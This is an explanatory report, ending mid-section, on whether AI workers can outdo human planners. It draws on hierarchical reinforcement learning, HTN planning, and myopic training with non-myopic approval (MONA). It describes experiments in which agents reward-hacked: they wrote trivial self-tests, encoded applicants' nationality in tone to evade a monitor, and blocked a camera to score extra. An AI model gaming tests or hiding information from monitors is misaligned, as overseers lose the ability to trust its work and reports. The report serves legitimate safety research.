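# Whether AI systems directed by people can do better than their human planners

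## People set the subgoals and AI systems carry them out

In much present-day use of AI, a person or an organisation picks a series of intermediate results that should add up to some final aim, and AI systems produce those results, usually one short task at a time. Software firms work this way because it is convenient. Some AI safety researchers want people to keep picking the intermediate results even once AI systems could do so themselves. Their proposals raise the question of whether such a system can ever do better than the judgment of its human planners.

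For example, a company that sells appointment software to dental clinics might hear from them that too many patients miss their appointments. A team lead at the company decides that the software should send reminders by text message. She splits the job among coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. One agent adds a field for the patient's mobile number, another writes the service that sends a message the day before each appointment, a third builds the page where a clinic can change the wording, and a fourth writes the tests. The lead is the *planner*, each agent is a *worker*, and each assignment is a *subgoal*, an intermediate result that the planner assigns as a step towards the final aim (here, fewer missed appointments). A product committee or a whole firm can also be a planner.

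Actual use comes fairly close to this division of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each one as planning (what the task is, the general approach and when the work is finished) or execution (how to carry it out, including the choice of files, code and commands). People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and about 20 percent of the execution decisions. These figures come from a vendor studying its own product, and they rely on a model to sort the decisions. They also exclude sessions that ran without a person taking part, so they probably overstate people's share of the planning across all use of the tool.

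The 30 percent of planning decisions that people did not make also show that the line between "what" and "how" is blurry. For example, the lead never said whether the reminder service should try again, send an email or give up when a text message fails to arrive, so the agent chooses. Any worker does some planning inside its subgoal, but the lead is the planner because she sets the subgoals.

Developers also keep the subgoals small. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 more. Eleven of the 13 were creating new features, and all eleven kept control of the design. Most wrote the plan themselves, and the rest revised an agent's draft or had an agent polish their own. They gave their agents a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let an agent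 carry out more than six at once.

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, first studied the writings of four early adopters from 2025. All four made the decisions about architecture and technology themselves; their agents could draft a specification or suggest alternatives but could not decide. But the follow-up survey of practitioners in 2026 found that agents were much more involved, though people were still accountable.

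### Why some researchers want people to keep the planning

The lead plans because, unlike the agents, she knows the clinics. The safety researchers have another reason for having people plan, based on how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens those that tend to lead to reward. If the reward depends on the outcome of a long job, training strengthens early actions because of their later effects, including ones that no person foresaw or would understand.

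In an example similar to the clinic case, Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* describes an AI system that writes software and also writes the tests that will grade its future work. If training rewards its total score over many tasks, the system can raise that total by writing one faulty test, accepting a low score for it, and then getting high scores on later tasks. It gains nothing from doing this if training rewards each task separately.

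*Myopic training* rewards a system only for its current step or short task and ignores later outcomes. Used alone, it would give systems little reason to take steps whose benefits come later, so *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) pairs it with *non-myopic approval*, which rewards a step based on an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. The foresight behind the reward is then a person's. David Lindner, who worked on the method, described it to the podcast host Daniel Filan as letting an agent act for perhaps an hour and judging whether its approach is good, whereas the usual method would let it act for a day and judge the result.

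The most extreme worry is that AI systems will take control from people altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that any plan to do this would be complex and take a long time, which makes systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that having people do some of the sub-tasks in a larger system of AI components would be a useful check. But it says this check is likely to come under pressure, because people are slow and each human step will hold up the system more as the machines get faster.

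None of this removes the danger entirely. Barak and Edelman concede that training in short episodes could still produce long-term goals by accident, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a worker can cheat within a single step. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was current and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, and they expected powerful systems to come from training on short-term objectives. By 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that developers were increasingly training language models with reinforcement learning over many steps.

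That last development matters for the team lead because the safety argument depends on how her agents were trained, and dividing the labour changes only how they are used. If they were trained with rewards for day-long jobs, giving them hour-long jobs now does not undo whatever they learned. Checking their work more often gives her some protection, but the argument about incentives requires both a human planner and agents whose training never rewarded jobs much longer than a subgoal.

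### Three ways for the plan to fail

When the agents do exactly what the lead asked and every test passes, but the clinics still have empty chairs, it can be hard to tell from outside which mistake the planner made.

Suppose patients remember their appointments but mostly miss them because the clinics take cancellations only by phone during working hours, when the patients are at work. Reminders are then a *wrong subgoal*. Better agents would help the lead get the reminder feature sooner, but it wouldn't reduce missed appointments.

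Suppose instead that patients forget their appointments and reminders help. The lead has built reminder systems before, and she writes the assignment the way she would have coded it. She asks for one message, sent a day ahead, that patients can't reply to. With little more effort, the agent could have let patients cancel by replying, which would free the slot for someone else. Her subgoal serves the aim but settles details that the aim left open, so it is *needlessly narrow*.

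Narrow subgoals can be useful. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed complained that agents may do more than the task requires, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. In the survey, 28 respondents called agents suitable for following well-defined plans and two disagreed. Seven called them unsuitable for vague or open-ended tasks, and none called them suitable for such tasks. These are opinions about the agents of 2025, from respondents recruited partly for their interest in AI. Still, a lead who has watched an agent rewrite half a module will set a narrower task next time, and she can't always know beforehand which restrictions will make the result worse.

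The remaining failure is to miss an *opportunity that only the worker is placed to notice*. One agent is assigned to write tests for the old booking module, which contains a waiting list that an earlier team built and never switched on. Connected to the cancellations, the list would fill the empty slots almost by itself. The lead may have excellent judgment, but she joined after that team had left and has never opened the module, so she doesn't know the list is there. The agent sees the list as it reads through the code, but its assignment is only to write the tests.

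Organisation theorists described this gap long before coding agents existed. Ververs and colleagues use Malone and Crowston's framework, in which a group can choose its tasks by breaking a goal down from the top or by identifying goals from the bottom up. The lead's arrangement currently works only from the top. Better planning might have caught the phone-line problem, and looser wording would have allowed the replies, but the waiting list can be added to the plan only if a worker can report upwards and someone takes the report into account.

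### What it would mean to beat the planner

The whole system outperforms its planner in one simple and undisputed sense, which is that the lead will produce more software with her agents than alone. One developer in the study by Huang and colleagues finished a migration to the React library in three days and estimated that it would have taken him two weeks by himself. Anthropic found that people outside software occupations reached verified success in 29 percent of sessions that produced code, compared with 34 percent for people in software occupations. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if a classifier judges that the person got what they set out to get and finds at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or committed work. Many of the people outside software occupations presumably could not have written the code on their own.

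But in each of these cases a person had already decided what to build. The three-day migration shows that agents can migrate software quickly, but not whether the migration was the best use of the developer's week. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can judge what to do better than its human planner.

Anthropic's data weakly suggest that this judgment matters. Sessions reached verified success 15 percent of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and between 28 and 33 percent of the time when the user was rated intermediate or better, after adjustment for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors. But the better-rated users may have differed in ways nobody measured. A model also rated the user's expertise from the transcript of the same session, based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user,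 so a session that went badly may have made its user look like a novice. Success here means that users got what they set out to get, so a perfectly built reminder service counts even if it was the wrong thing to build. The figures can therefore show that a planner's knowledge helps with the chosen task, but not whether the task was well chosen.

The *planning ceiling* is the limit that a planner's judgment sets on what the whole system achieves. It has two forms, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people meaning different ones.

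- **The strong form:** the system can do no better than the plan its planner would write.
- **The weak form:** the system can do no better than the best available plan its planner would recognise as good.

Let V(p) be the value of plan p when the workers carry it out as well as they can. Let w be the plan that the planner would write unaided, and let R be the set of available plans that she would recognise as good if someone proposed them. The strong form caps the system at V(w), and the weak form caps it at the highest V(p) among the plans in R. As long as the planner approves of her own plan, w belongs to R, so the weak ceiling can't be lower than the strong one. How much higher it is depends on how many good plans she would accept but would never have thought of. Both ceilings can rise, because better workers can raise V(p) for any plan, including a mediocre one. This is one reason a firm's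 results can keep improving for years without settling the dispute.

Under the strong form, the clinic gets well-built reminders and nothing else. Under the weak form, the lead can do better if someone tells her about the phone lines or the waiting list, because she would see the point at once. Some plans lie beyond even the weak form's limit. For example, an agent might fit a model to eight years of bookings and propose double-booking certain slots in a pattern that has no explanation simpler than the model itself. The lead could not tell whether the plan was good or bad. Barak and Edelman describe the same problem at the scale of a company, where an "AI CEO" has a strategy with no compact justification, so people would have to follow it blindly or not at all.

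The weak form sets an upper limit, and a real planner may do much worse. R contains every plan that *looks* good to her, including some bad ones. If she is shown ten persuasive proposals, she could pick one worse than the plan she would have written herself. The optimistic side therefore has to show that good plans exist, that people would accept them, and that people would reject the bad plans offered with them.

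Those who hold the strong form conclude that the system can do no better than its planners, however good the workers become. Advocates of myopic training tend to grant that there is some limit, but think it worth accepting to get AI systems whose long-range plans people can understand. Others defend only the weak form, arguing that people can often choose a plan they could not have written. This difference in difficulty between producing good plans and recognising them is called the *generation-verification gap*. Sceptics reply that AI advice only hides the limit, since a planner who can't check the advice is letting the AI do the planning, and one who can check it is still relying on her own judgment. Some would let an AI worker challenge a subgoal before carrying it out, if it has a reason to think the subgoal mistaken.

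## The case that the system can do no better than its planners

The strong form of the claim that a system can do no better than its planners has a close counterpart in hierarchical reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research in which a programmer splits a problem into subtasks and a learning algorithm works out how to do each one. The programmer corresponds to the planner, and the learned behaviours correspond to the workers. The problems are often small enough for researchers to compute the best possible behaviour and measure how much worse the system does because of the programmer's choices.

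*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) explains the idea with a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has to collect a passenger from one of four marked places and take him to one of the same four. It has six *primitive actions*, the smallest steps available: a move in each of four directions, a pick-up and a put-down. It loses one point for every action and earns 20 for a delivery.

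The programmer arranges these actions into a *task hierarchy*. The whole job has two subtasks, getting the passenger and delivering him. Each uses a smaller subtask, driving to a given place, followed by a pick-up or a put-down. For every subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and how desirable each way of ending it is, and the algorithm learns the rest. The desirability of each ending is a number called a *pseudo-reward*, which the algorithm adds to the ordinary points during learning and leaves out of the final score.

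A hierarchy restricts what the system can learn in two ways. The taxi can't pick anyone up during the driving subtask, because the programmer left that action out. Each subtask also runs until it reaches one of its end states, so the system's path has to go through end states the programmer chose.

### What "best" means inside a hierarchy

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation. An *optimal* policy earns the highest expected total reward of all policies. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest expected total reward among the policies that the hierarchy allows. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask's policy earns the highest expected reward for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. A subtask's reward is the points collected while it runs plus the pseudo-reward for how it ends.

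V(opt), V(hier) and V(rec) are the rewards earned by the optimal, hierarchically optimal and recursively optimal policies. V(opt) ≥ V(hier) ≥ V(rec), because a hierarchy can only remove policies and a recursively optimal policy is one of those that remain. The total loss, V(opt) − V(rec), is therefore the sum of V(opt) − V(hier) and V(hier) − V(rec), and each part comes from a different mistake by the planner.

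V(opt) − V(hier) is the value lost because the hierarchy excludes the best policy. All three failures at the dental clinics are losses of this kind. The lead's plan has no subtask for letting patients cancel outside working hours, her wording rules out replies to the reminders, and no agent has the job of switching on the waiting list. Even if every agent understood the final aim perfectly, they could not recover this loss while keeping to her assignments.

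V(hier) − V(rec) is the loss that occurs when the subgoals are right but the planner's description of a finished subgoal leaves out something that later steps need. In the clinic example, suppose the agent that adds the field for mobile numbers can store them either as free text or in a standard format. Both versions pass its tests and free text is quicker to build, so the agent chooses free text. The agent that writes the reminder service then inherits thousands of numbers it can't reliably dial, even though each agent did the best thing for its own assignment.

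This second loss matters a great deal for the safety proposals, because myopic training produces workers that incur it. A worker whose reward stops at the end of its subgoal has no reason to finish in a way that suits the next worker, unless the planner rewards it for doing so.

### A maze with two doors

Dietterich shows the loss in a maze of two rooms connected by two doors. A robot starts somewhere in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room, and it loses one point for every move. The programmer defines two subtasks, leaving the left room and reaching the goal, and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of zero. But the upper door is worth −2, since the goal is two moves beyond it, and the lower door is worth −6.

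The robot learns to leave by the nearest door. Suppose the upper door is d steps away and the lower door is k steps nearer. The route through the upper door takes d + 2 moves, and the route through the lower door takes d − k + 6. The robot takes the lower door, which adds 4 − k moves when k is less than four. It makes three extra moves if the lower door is one step nearer, and one if it is three steps nearer. At four steps the routes are equally long, and beyond that the lower route is shorter.

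The problem is that the robot in the left room lacks information about the other room. More training wouldn't help, since the robot already leaves by the shortest path. The subtasks aren't wrong either, because any route to the goal has to leave the left room first, and the hierarchy allows the robot to use the upper door.

The programmer can fix this by setting the doors' pseudo-rewards to their true values, −2 and −6. The robot then compares d + 2 with d − k + 6 while still in the left room and always picks the better door. Dietterich notes that, in general, a recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal if the programmer can "guess the right values" for the end states and every primitive action is available within the subtask.

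However, −2 and −6 are the lengths of the best routes through the right-hand room. A programmer who knows them has already solved the second half of the maze, which the system was meant to solve. Dietterich says that to define any subtask correctly, the programmer essentially has to guess how much reward the best policy would get from every state in which the subtask can end. Believers in the strong form can draw considerable support from this, because the result depends on a forecast that only the planner supplies, and a more capable worker inside the subtask does nothing to improve that forecast. Non-myopic approval, the overseer's forecast that Farquhar and colleagues pair with myopic training, has the same role as the pseudo-reward and the same weakness.

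The forecast doesn't have to be exact, though. Only the difference between the doors affects the robot's choice. If the programmer believes the upper door saves g moves when it really saves four, the robot never loses more moves than the error in g. If the programmer guesses three, the robot loses at most one. Dietterich's own method was cruder. He gave every acceptable end state a pseudo-reward of 0 and every other end state a large penalty such as −100, and he reports that this worked very well on his test problems. A test suite that an agent's code must pass grades the work in much the same way. But pass-or-fail scoring can't distinguish between two acceptable doors, so it wouldn't reduce the loss in the maze.

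Even the test for when a subtask is finished is easy to get wrong. Dietterich describes what happens if the robot can also move west and the programmer says that the right-hand subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. He calls this a very natural definition, as it resembles the one for the left room. But from most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door into the left room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever. A more capable robot would follow the same faulty definition and reach the wrong door sooner.

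The values can also come from experience. Dietterich credits Dean and Lin with a procedure that guesses what each door is worth, solves the whole problem, corrects the guesses from the result, and solves the problem again. He reports that they proved it converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but notes that the repeated solving may take as long as learning without any hierarchy. A worse drawback for the safety proposals is that the worker's training is no longer myopic if what happens in the second room sets the reward for leaving the first. A planner who wants to keep it myopic has to forecast the value of each door herself.

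### When the worker may add steps of its own

One result in the same literature shows how the limit can be removed. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) developed a framework of *options*, which are ready-made policies for acting over a stretch of time. In the simple version that Dietterich discusses, the programmer writes each option in full and the system learns only when to use each one. With a fixed set of options, the system converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. But Dietterich reports that if the programmer also makes the primitive actions available as one-step options, the system converges to the optimal policy.

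Human suggestions limit how well the worker can do only when it has to use them. To avoid that limit, the clinics could give an agent the real aim (fewer missed appointments), the lead's reminder plan as one option, and permission to take any other step it can. In the long run, this agent would suffer none of the three failures, but it would also have taken over the planning, leaving the lead as an adviser. The result therefore gives little reason to hope that people can keep choosing the subgoals and still get optimal performance.

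The guarantee also holds only in the long run. Convergence proofs of this kind assume that the system keeps trying every action in every situation that recurs, which a dental clinic would not tolerate for long. Dietterich adds that once the primitive actions are available, it is hard to prove anything about how much the options speed up learning, and that they may even slow it down.

Researchers in classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions instead of learning from rewards, met the same limit. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) describes *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning. A person writes *methods*, each a way to break a task into smaller ones. The program starts with a large task and applies methods until only primitive tasks remain. The paper's example is a trip from Washington to Las Vegas, with a method that breaks travelling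 into renting a car and driving. If nobody has written another method for travelling, the program will never propose a flight.

An HTN planner accepts only plans that it can derive from the methods, whereas an older kind of planner accepts any sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Erol and colleagues treat this restriction as a useful feature. Suppose the goal is to be in New York and the traveller has no driver's licence. The traveller could learn to drive, pass the test and then make the trip, but the person writing the methods may find that plan absurd and can allow driving only for someone who already has a licence. In such a case the planner rules out a plan that the writer never wanted, so some of the loss measured by V(opt) − V(hier) may reflect a preference that nobody wrote into the goal.

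The method writer can also forget something. Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, studied a more permissive kind of planning that addresses this. The program must still break down the initial task by the human methods, but it may also insert primitive tasks that no method mentions. Alford, Bercher and Aha, in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, point out that a person can then write only part of the hierarchy and let the program add missing tasks during planning.

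With task insertion, the human author still determines some of what a plan must contain, but no longer everything it may contain. A program planning the clinic project could add the waiting list, or a way to cancel at night, if its goal required one. If every method in the library used the reminders, the program would still have to include them, even if they did nothing. Task insertion can therefore make up for an opportunity the planner missed, but it doesn't remove a wrong subgoal.

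Without insertion, no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a solution exists, but Geier and Bercher prove that one can when insertion is allowed. Their proof cuts out the parts of a plan in which a task breaks down into another copy of itself, since insertion can put back any action that was needed there. If a solution exists, there is one with at most b^|C| × (2^|L| + 1) tasks, where b is the number of tasks in the largest method, |C| the number of non-primitive task names and |L| the number of basic facts that can be true or false. A program can in principle check every candidate up to that size. The bound is far too large for this to be practical, but the result shows that requiring a system to follow human methods can make a problem harder to solve, as well as making the solutions worse.

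### Waiting for people to decide

The formal results concern the quality of plans. Gwern argues separately, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that even a system with excellent human planners will lose to one that doesn't wait for them. The argument is against "tool AIs", which only compute and advise while people approve and carry out every action. It applies less strongly to the workers in this report, which act within their subgoals, but it still applies wherever they have to stop for a person's decision.

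Part of the argument concerns speed and relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process becomes when only some of its steps speed up. If people's decisions take a share h of the total time and machines do everything else s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, which never exceeds 1/h however large s becomes. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, a person who accounts for half the delay in each decision would limit the system to at most twice its speed. If the lead at the software company spends one day in five deciding what to build, perfect agents could make her team at most five times faster, a limit that a competitor without that day would not have.

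How much this matters depends on the work. In trading, whoever is microseconds faster makes the money, and the programs choose among a small set of predefined actions. A clinic that gets its reminder feature on Thursday instead of Monday loses very little, and if reminders were the wrong feature, getting them sooner would not have helped. The lead can also reduce h by setting larger subgoals and deciding less often, but she then gives up some of the control that the arrangement was meant to preserve. The developers whom Huang and colleagues observed used short prompts and accepted frequent stops to keep that control.

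Gwern also argues that autonomous systems will make better decisions. An agent can match any tool by only giving advice, and it can do better when acting helps. This argument resembles the result about primitive actions and depends on a similar condition, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and enough time to benefit from its experiments. The argument also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't follow that the agent a company actually trains will pursue the company's aim. Safety researchers originally wanted human planners because they worried that it might not.

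The most concrete case in the essay is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the programs do most of the playing and won by picking among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people's contribution shrank until it was mainly preparing openings. Chess is an unusually favourable case for the machines, since the rules fix the aim and every game ends with a clear result. In contrast, much of the lead's work is deciding what would count as an improvement for the clinics.

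Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of autonomous agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. If that is right, human planners could disappear from a market even where their plans were good, because being slower or slightly worse than a rival can be enough to lose.

### How large the loss is

The definitions and the maze don't show how large the loss is in real work. Dietterich warns that recursively optimal policies may be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones. But he measured a small loss in a navigation problem devised by Leslie Kaelbling, in which an agent crosses a map by aiming at a series of landmarks. Letting the agent drop a subtask partway saved about one move per trip on average, and learning without any hierarchy saved about one more.

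In return, the hierarchical system learned the same problem roughly three times as fast as the one without a hierarchy, provided that each subtask could ignore facts irrelevant to it. When subtasks could not ignore those facts, it learned much more slowly. In the taxi problem, which has 500 possible situations and six actions, an ordinary learner has to estimate 3,000 values. The hierarchical learner in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* needs only 632, because a subtask for driving to a given place can ignore where the passenger wants to go next.

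The robot takes the wrong door because it learned to leave the room without regard to the goal, but this isolation also lets it reuse what it learned wherever the goal is. Dietterich weighed the two effects and recommended isolating subtasks and relaxing the isolation where needed. The theorems compare policies after unlimited learning. With limited time, a system confined to a decent human hierarchy may well do better than an unrestricted one that is still exploring.

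We can't apply the figure of one or two moves to companies, because it comes from tiny worlds with exact scores, where the person who wrote the hierarchies could see the whole map. The lead can't see all of hers, and she may lose all of the benefit she hoped for if a subgoal is wrong. The formal work shows that a loss can exist and where it comes from, but we need evidence about real plans to estimate its size.

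The theorems also assume a fixed hierarchy, while people revise theirs. If the lead releases the reminders, sees no change and asks the clinics why, her next plan may include online cancellation, which would raise V(hier). Dietterich named the diagnosis and repair of faulty hierarchies as an important goal for research. A defender of the strong form can correctly answer that the revised plan is still hers, so the ceiling has moved only as far as her judgment has. But this makes the claim much less pessimistic, since a planner who keeps learning may have no fixed ceiling.

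What she can learn depends on what her plans reveal. If patients miss as many appointments as before, she has good evidence that the reminders aren't working, and a few phone calls might uncover the problem with cancellations. But nothing in the clinics' figures would lead her to look at the waiting list.

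## The case for accepting the limit in exchange for safety

Some safety researchers agree that a system with human planners will miss opportunities like the waiting list, but they still prefer it. A system that can find good plans its planner can't understand can also find bad ones she would never catch, and these researchers would give up the good plans to avoid the bad ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an early version in 2014 called *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer is whoever judges the agent's steps, so at the software company it would be the team lead. Farquhar and colleagues say Christiano's proposal had much the same aim as their own method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic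 approval).

An ordinary chess program looks for moves that win, but an approval-directed one looks for moves that its overseer would consider good, and an overseer who plays poorly will consider some losing moves good. Christiano accepted this limit. He wrote that whichever of the two is less able, the agent or the overseer, limits the quality of the decisions, because the agent takes a step only if it looks good to both. If the agent turns out to be far cleverer than the overseer expected, its extra ability is wasted.

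In return, he expected mistakes to do less damage. An overseer who rates everything carelessly gets a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who could fix it.

One of Christiano's two answers to the limit was to start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together in small stages. This works only if each overseer can recognise a real improvement in the next one, so the weak form of the limit still applies, but to overseers instead of plans.

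His other answer was that many approved steps may add up to a decision too subtle for the overseer to understand. The lead could approve every step in building the model that proposes double-booking and still not know why it picks Tuesdays at ten. This raises the limit but sacrifices some safety, because she understands how the plan was produced but not the plan itself.

### How MONA changes what an agent learns

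At each step t of a job, an agent in training takes an action and receives a reward r(t). Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … up to the end of the job,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Purely myopic training keeps only r(t). MONA adds a second term and favours the action with the highest value of

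r(t) + A(t),

where A(t) is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's forecast of the action's later usefulness. If the lead says that storing phone numbers in the standard format will help later, the agent gets the credit now.

The method targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that work only in combination, such as writing a faulty test and later exploiting it. MONA excludes the later reward when training the first step, so the agent gains nothing by preparing for it. Farquhar and colleagues formalize this with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward used in its training. Under MONA, every such path ends at the current step's reward or approval, though the agent can still gain by impressing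 the overseer within that step.

An agent trained this way can also provably do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer rates each step by how well the job would go if she finished it herself from there, and suppose her forecasts are right. An agent that always takes the step she rates highest will do at least as well as she would have done alone, because it could always copy her, and it departs from her choice only when another step leads to a better result even with her finishing the job.

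Suppose that in Dietterich's maze a programmer always leaves the left room by the lower door, although she knows that the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If leaving the room counts as one step, the robot combines the distance to each door with her ratings of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, and takes the shorter total route. Its route is then shorter than hers whenever the upper door is better. But if every move counts as a step, she rates each move on the assumption that she will then go on to the lower door, so the robot uses the upper door only when standing right in front of it.

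The strong form of the ceiling does not hold in general, and the size of the step partly determines how far a worker can improve on its planner. The guarantee depends on correct forecasts. For example, a lead who wrongly expects reminders to work will overrate every step towards them.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, two for Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and one for a much simpler program. In the language tasks, both kinds of training used the same feedback.

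The coding task resembles Barak and Edelman's example of a system that writes its own tests. The agent first writes ten tests for a short Python problem. A second model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but it is not instructed to check that they cover the problem. The agent then writes a program and earns a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passes.

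After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, proper tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the proper tests.

Trivial tests are still correct tests, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent didn't write them too. When Filan asked about this, Lindner said the scoring model probably gave fuller tests higher scores even without instructions to do so. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The agent probably wrote good tests because of how the overseer scored them, and not only because MONA removed the incentive to write bad ones.

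In the loan task, the agent summarises an application, then accepts or rejects the applicant from the summary alone. While the agent writes the summary, a monitor penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

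The MONA agent performed about as well as it could without using nationality. The ordinary agent did better, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers swapped the nationality on an application and changed nothing else, only the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid them.

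The MONA agent was the worse lender by the score used in training. But its designers did not want nationality to affect the decision, and the agent appeared to do worse because the score left out this preference. Erol and colleagues were similarly glad to exclude absurd travel plans.

The researchers deliberately put traps in these tasks. They also had to tell the coding model that it was a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to learn much from them. Another experiment, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because the agents never settled into colluding. The researchers had expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The results are good evidence that MONA can stop a multi-step hack where one exists, but they give little indication of how much useful planning it would prevent in real work.

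### How much a poor forecaster costs

The remaining task measures the effect of the planner's judgment directly. An agent on a small grid, usually four squares by four, has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns one point, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

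Farquhar and colleagues set each position's approval rating to the score that a program doing the job as intended would go on to achieve from there. Since that program would never exploit a blocked camera, its ratings gave the agent no reason to block the camera. The researchers then made the overseer worse by adding random errors to the ratings. They also varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of moves ahead whose rewards count in training, from one (MONA proper) to the full fifty.

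With perfect ratings, an agent with a horizon of one move did the job properly, and agents with long horizons blocked the camera. As the ratings got worse, short-horizon agents increasingly failed to do the job at all, and they needed a longer horizon to make up for the errors. Even when the ratings had large errors, agents with some horizons did good work without cheating. Lindner told Filan that the workable range was about 5 to 15 moves.

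A worse forecaster raises the lower end of this range, because the agent has to work out more for itself. The upper end depends on how many moves the trick takes. When the researchers changed the boxes so that it took two or three to block the camera, the agent could safely look further ahead. So an agent can compensate for a planner's poor foresight by looking further ahead itself, but only until it can see far enough to cheat. In practice, nobody knows how many moves the shortest trick takes, so a cautious company would have to guess low.

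Very noisy approval ratings can also be worse than none. An agent trained with no approval term needed a longer horizon to do the job, but it cheated less than one trained on very noisy ratings.

Looking further ahead does not always improve the result, either. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two paths. In a version that keeps their totals, one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only the first reward picks the path that totals 91. An agent that counts the first two compares −9 with 9 and picks the path that totals −91. They therefore could not prove that a shorter horizon always reduces performance, or that it always rules out a given class of hacks.

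The camera experiment's bigger weakness is that it modelled bad judgment as random error. Random errors partly cancel out, because the planner overrates one idea and underrates the next. But the lead who believes in reminders makes the same error every time, and an agent trained on her ratings would learn to build reminders very well. Lindner agreed with Filan that random noise is fairly harmless and that systematic bias could be more of a problem. He hoped people would correct a bias once an agent showed them a better choice, and said this might be a crux.

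### Six ways to decide what to approve

MONA does not specify how the overseer makes her forecast, and this choice largely determines how high the limit is. Farquhar and colleagues list six options, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | What limits the plan | What safety it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the job and approves steps that would help her do so | Her own way of doing the job | The least of the six |
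| She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | What she can recognise as useful | A persuasive step may win approval without being good |
| She relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | What the forecaster can foresee | The forecaster may expect a high reward without telling her that it comes from cheating |
| She finishes the job herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward she gets | What she can achieve, even by accident | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
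| The agent finishes the job in a simulator | What the agent can find there | Almost everything, except protection from tricks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the job for real | Nothing on the planner's side | Everything, since this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first method is closest to the strong form of the ceiling. If an agent proposes that patients cancel by replying to the reminder, a lead who could not build a reply system gives the idea no credit, because it would not help her finish the job. Under the second method, she can approve it because she sees its point and expects the agent to handle the rest. This is the weak form of the ceiling, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out.

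Methods further down the table let the system use plans that the overseer doesn't understand, which also weakens the protection. When the researchers tested the fourth method on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model stood in for the overseer. It made the decision from the agent's summary, and the outcome determined the approval. The agent learned to sway this copy through the tone of the summary, so nationality affected the decisions again, even though the agent was no longer preparing anything for its own later steps.

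*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses the same grid with learned approval. It treats the range between these methods as an open problem, since MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. A company that improved its planners' ratings by checking them against results would be making its approval depend more on outcomes.

### The price its inventors admit

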